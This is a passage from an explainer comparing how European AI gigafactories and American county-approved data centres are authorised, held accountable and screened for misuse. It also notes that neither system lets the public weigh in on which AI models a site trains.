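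Americans have more opportunities to block a site, because it may need separate approvals for land, water and power, and voters can remove the officials who grant them. But each refusal applies to only one site. A developer with enough money can redesign the project, go to court or try another county, and residents then have to organise again.

Rules and lines of responsibility are clearer in Europe. If a gigafactory never opens, EuroHPC JU can hold every member of the consortium responsible. If Project Blue fails, Pima County can try to buy back the land, but most other losses are a matter between private companies. However, the European public might not learn why a gigafactory failed, because the relevant contracts may be confidential.

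Misuse is harder to deal with in both systems. Suppose a customer uses rented chips to run thousands of harmful AI agents. A gigafactory operator must screen its users, so EuroHPC JU could ask how that customer gained access. An American county has no such duty to enforce. Neither system requires the operator to explain itself to the people living nearby.

### Does anyone ask about the AI?

Neither process includes public consultation on what kind of AI a site should be used to build. Pima County's deeper review can cover water, energy, extreme heat, wildfire and a developer's past performance, but not the models that customers will train there. New York's moratorium applies from 50 megawatts and several of Ohio's bans from 25, regardless of whether a site is used to stream films or automate AI research. EU residents have no say in the selection.

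There are good reasons not to let a local board decide this question. A township of 2,277 people cannot test a frontier model, and the data centre's user may change after the vote, as happened at Project Blue. A model trained in Michigan can affect people anywhere, so the site's neighbours have no special claim to decide whether the model should exist, though they do have one over noise, water and land.

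The European Parliament and national governments passed the AI Act, which sets rules for the models that a gigafactory's customers offer in the EU, but elected representatives have not voted on whether gigafactories should train frontier models at all. In the United States, California and New York have passed safety laws for frontier developers, but Congress has not.
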